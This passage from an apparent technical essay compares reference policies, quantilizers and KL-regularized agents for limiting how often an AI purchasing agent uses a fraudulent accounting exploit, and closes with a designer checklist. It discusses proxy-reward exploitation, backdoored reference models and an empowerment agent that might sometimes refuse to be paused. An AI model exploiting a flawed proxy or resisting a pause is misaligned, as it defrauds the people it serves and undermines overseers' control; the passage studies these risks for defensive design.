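The do-nothing reference does badly with both agents, although it uses the exploit only 1% of the time. When it acts, it chooses the exploit one time in three. Both agents have to act much more often than the reference, and a single exploit yields as much proxy utility as five orders from the new supplier.

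### A lower aspiration

Suppose the designers ask for 0.7 instead of 0.8.

| Reference | Tilt | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Uniform | 5.2% | 25% |
| Human | 0.17% | 0.0012% |
| Pretrained | 0.67% | 0.11% |

Lowering the target from 0.80 to 0.70 makes the exploit about ten times less likely under the tilt of the human reference, a far larger reduction than the hundredfold cleaner reference gave. The human reference already reaches 0.62, so the agent now has to add only 0.08 instead of 0.18. With the do-nothing reference, the agent still has to add more than 0.6, and the risk barely changes. A lower target makes the tilt much safer only if the reference nearly meets that target on its own.

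An aspiration can also be too high for any reference to help. Without the exploit, no policy can exceed an expected utility of 1. To reach 1.2, an agent must use the exploit at least 5% of the time, regardless of its reference or distance measure.

### The same task without the exploit

If the company repairs the accounting fault, every agent becomes safe in the relevant sense, and the references differ only in the ordinary behavior they produce. The table shows the tilt for an aspiration of 0.8, with each reference rescaled to cover the three remaining actions.

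| Reference | Do nothing | Usual order | New supplier | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 17% | 7% | 76% | 3.11 |
| Uniform | 9% | 28% | 63% | 0.24 |
| Human | 1% | 48% | 51% | 0.28 |
| Pretrained | 1% | 46% | 52% | 0.20 |

The do-nothing reference now produces the least conventional agent, even though it looks cautious. The agent uses the untested supplier three quarters of the time because the reference doesn't reflect people's preference for the usual one. This reference also requires a divergence of 3.11 nats, compared with 0.30 when the exploit was available. A budget of one nat would therefore have allowed the agent to commit fraud but would prevent it from doing the job honestly.

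All four quantilizers split their orders equally between the usual supplier and the new one, since that is the only mixture of the two worth 0.8. But their ratio caps differ: about 50 for the do-nothing reference, 1.5 for the uniform one, 2.5 for the human one and 2 for the pretrained one. The uniform reference has the strictest cap but is the one we have the least reason to trust, so a designer can't compare references by their caps alone.

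### Combining references

Designers with two imperfect references might hope to combine their strengths. The obvious way is to average them:

m(a) = ½ · ρ₁(a) + ½ · ρ₂(a)

Since m(a) is never less than half of ρ₁(a), the log ratio of any policy to the average is at most ln 2 larger than its log ratio to ρ₁. Therefore

KL(π‖m) ≤ KL(π‖ρ₁) + ln 2

and the same holds for ρ₂. An agent that is close to either reference is thus within an extra 0.69 nats of the average. This is useful when the references cover different situations, such as domestic and foreign purchases. But the average also inherits half of each reference's catastrophic mass. Averaging the human and pretrained references gives an exploit probability of 0.05%, about 50 times the human reference's.

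A stricter method is to take the lower of the two probabilities for each action and rescale. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, analyze this method as a way to keep models from reproducing copyrighted works. They split a training set in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. A model may reproduce a work it has memorized, but the other model is very unlikely to produce the same work by chance, so the lower probability is tiny. Designers could split their demonstrations the same way. If one dishonest buyer's records appear in only one half, the imitator trained on the other half has no examples of that buyer's fraud to copy.

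The bound depends on the *overlap* of the references, which is the sum of the lower probabilities:

S = Σₐ min(ρ₁(a), ρ₂(a))

Rescaling divides by the overlap S, so any event is at most 1/S times as likely under the combination as under either reference. S also equals one minus the total variation distance between the two references. For the human and pretrained references, S is 0.95, so the combination is at most about 5% more likely than the human reference to use the exploit.

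A third method, which lies between these two, penalizes the agent for its KL divergence from each reference instead of combining the references first. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of these penalties has the same solution as a single penalty for diverging from the references' weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. With equal weights, each action's probability in that mean is proportional to the square root of the product of its two reference probabilities.

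The table applies all three methods to the human and pretrained references, with the exploit available and the aspiration at 0.8.

| Combined reference | Exploit under the reference | Tilt | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05% | 2.6% | 0.11% |
| Geometric mean | 0.01% | 2.1% | 0.022% |
| Lower probability | 0.0011% | 1.7% | 0.0025% |

Averaging makes the tilt slightly worse than with either reference alone. The average has more of the exploit than the human reference and less of the new supplier than the pretrained one, so the tilt relies more on the exploit. Taking the lower probability is clearly the best of the three here, though it barely improves on the human reference alone. Its advantage is that designers don't need to know which reference is clean.

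If one reference strictly does nothing, taking the lower probability also leaves the agent with no other option. The smeared do-nothing reference overlaps with the human one by only 0.12. A quantilizer that uses their lower probability commits the fraud 0.05% of the time, 20 times as often as with the human reference alone, because the combination has lost most of the legitimate orders. A pessimistic imitator uses the missing probability to ask a person for help instead of rescaling.

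With three or more references, designers can take the median probability of each action. For the uniform, human and pretrained references, the median equals the pretrained one and gives the exploit a probability of 0.1%, compared with 8.4% if the three are averaged. Kalai and colleagues prove that the median limits risk if a majority of the models are safe and overlap enough. They note that nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently, but this is not a problem with only four actions. They also expect more overlap when the possible answers are tightly constrained than in long free-form text, which favors combining references for choices such as which supplier to use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) builds on their consensus sampler by excluding models that it identifies as unsafe for the task. This should help against a model that is reliably bad at something, but less against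 one with a backdoor that has not yet affected its behavior.

Vyas and colleagues also describe a more practical procedure, which designers can adapt to check one reference against another. The agent samples an action from the pretrained model and discards it if the model makes it more than, for example, twice as likely as the human reference does. The agent always discards the exploit, which is 100 times as likely, but keeps the new supplier, which is only 1.25 times as likely. The check rejects just one sample in 1,000. However, it requires knowing the human probabilities well enough to detect such a ratio, and for rare actions, designers usually have only an imitator's estimate.

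### Distance as one safety criterion among several

SatisfIA instead combines the reference policy with other safety criteria. In the algorithm of Dima and colleagues, the aspiration determines what the agent must achieve on average, and a set of safety criteria, including KL divergence from a default policy, influences which actions it uses to do so.

In a one-step task like this one, the algorithm first draws a candidate from all the actions. If its utility is below 0.8, the algorithm draws a second candidate from the actions above 0.8, and if it is above, from those below. The agent then randomizes between the two so that the expected utility is exactly 0.8. For example, it would balance the usual order with an equal share of the new supplier, but with only a 4.5% share of the exploit. It draws each candidate with a probability proportional to

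exp(−β · Σⱼ αⱼ · gⱼ(a))

where gⱼ(a) is the action's score on criterion *j*, with higher scores being worse, αⱼ is the criterion's weight, and β sets how strictly the agent follows the criteria.

If distance from the reference is the only criterion and β · α = 1, the algorithm draws candidates in the reference's proportions. The exploit's overall probability is 7.9% with the do-nothing reference, 5.1% with the uniform one, 0.0003% with the human one and 0.024% with the pretrained one. Each is lower than the quantilizer's probability for the same reference. Proxy utility affects only the proportions of the final mixture, not how often the algorithm draws an action from a given group. A greatly overrated action needs only a small share of the mixture to balance one that falls short.

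Other criteria can supply information the reference lacks. Dima and colleagues propose *disordering potential*, the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause from the resulting state. Suppose the exploit gives the agent control of the company's payment system and raises this potential by 5 nats, or about 150 times as many equally likely futures. Adding the criterion with the same weight lowers the exploit's probability under the uniform reference from 5.1% to 0.07%. Such criteria are meant to help even where unsafe plans aren't rare, as Heitzig fears.

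The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the criteria and their weights, and the results can depend heavily on both. In the purchasing task, halving the weight on distance from the human reference raises the exploit's probability from 0.0003% to 0.054%, a factor of about 180. The algorithm is proven to make the agent meet its aspiration, but it has no general ratio cap to limit the damage from a badly chosen weight.

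Plausible criteria can also fail in unexpected ways. SatisfIA's members considered an agent that has a week to bring home 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. One rule meant to discourage extreme actions made it pick six apples on each of the first two days. A similar rule made it wait four days, then pick two apples on the fifth day and six on each of the last two. When the rules were added together, the agent still picked six apples on the first day. The members thought the rules failed because they didn't look ahead, so they turned to criteria that do, such as disordering potential. But those criteria require the probabilities of everything that might follow each action. In the purchasing task, the agent would need to predict what it could do with the payment system, whereas a human reference only requires a record of what buyers did.

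Heitzig, who leads SatisfIA, has since moved further away from reference policies. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that tries to increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They measure this power in bits, so a manager who can reliably choose among eight outcomes has three bits. If fraud ruined the company and left the manager only two options, the manager would have one bit. The agent would therefore have a reason to avoid the fraud even with no record of how buyers behave.

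Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, contrast this approach with impact measures that penalize departures from a baseline. They hope the single objective will lead the agent to accept correction and follow social norms without designers adding these behaviors separately. But the agent needs a model of how people behave given each possible goal, so errors in copying people can still mislead it. The 2025 paper lists some unwanted incentives, including sometimes refusing to be paused. And although the agent maximizes only softly, with some randomness, it maximizes a function of the state of the world, which SatisfIA had originally ruled out. Explicit criteria therefore seem useful for supplementing a trusted reference, but not yet for replacing one.

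### A checklist

When choosing a reference policy:

- Define the catastrophe and the largest probability of it that is tolerable over the agent's whole period of use.
- Check that a harmless policy can meet the aspiration. If none can, lower the aspiration.
- Calculate the reference's expected utility. The less the agent has to add, the less it will distort the reference.
- Look at the mixture of actions the reference takes when it does the task, leaving out the times it does nothing.
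- Calculate the *agent's* probability of catastrophe for the design that will actually run, and repeat the calculation with several guesses at how badly the proxy overrates the catastrophe.
- Remove any catastrophic action that a reliable check can identify, then add a ratio cap for those it misses.

Reject a reference if:

- it meets the aspiration mainly through its catastrophic actions, as the uniform reference does here;
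- the agent will have only a KL budget, and nobody can rule out that the reference sometimes acts catastrophically;
- the ratio cap requires a catastrophic mass too small for any feasible test to confirm;
- its good record belongs to people, but the agent will use an imitator whose errors on rare actions nobody has measured;
- it has no safe action in some situation the agent is likely to meet;
- it is a combination of models that probably share the same fault, for example because they learned from the same text.
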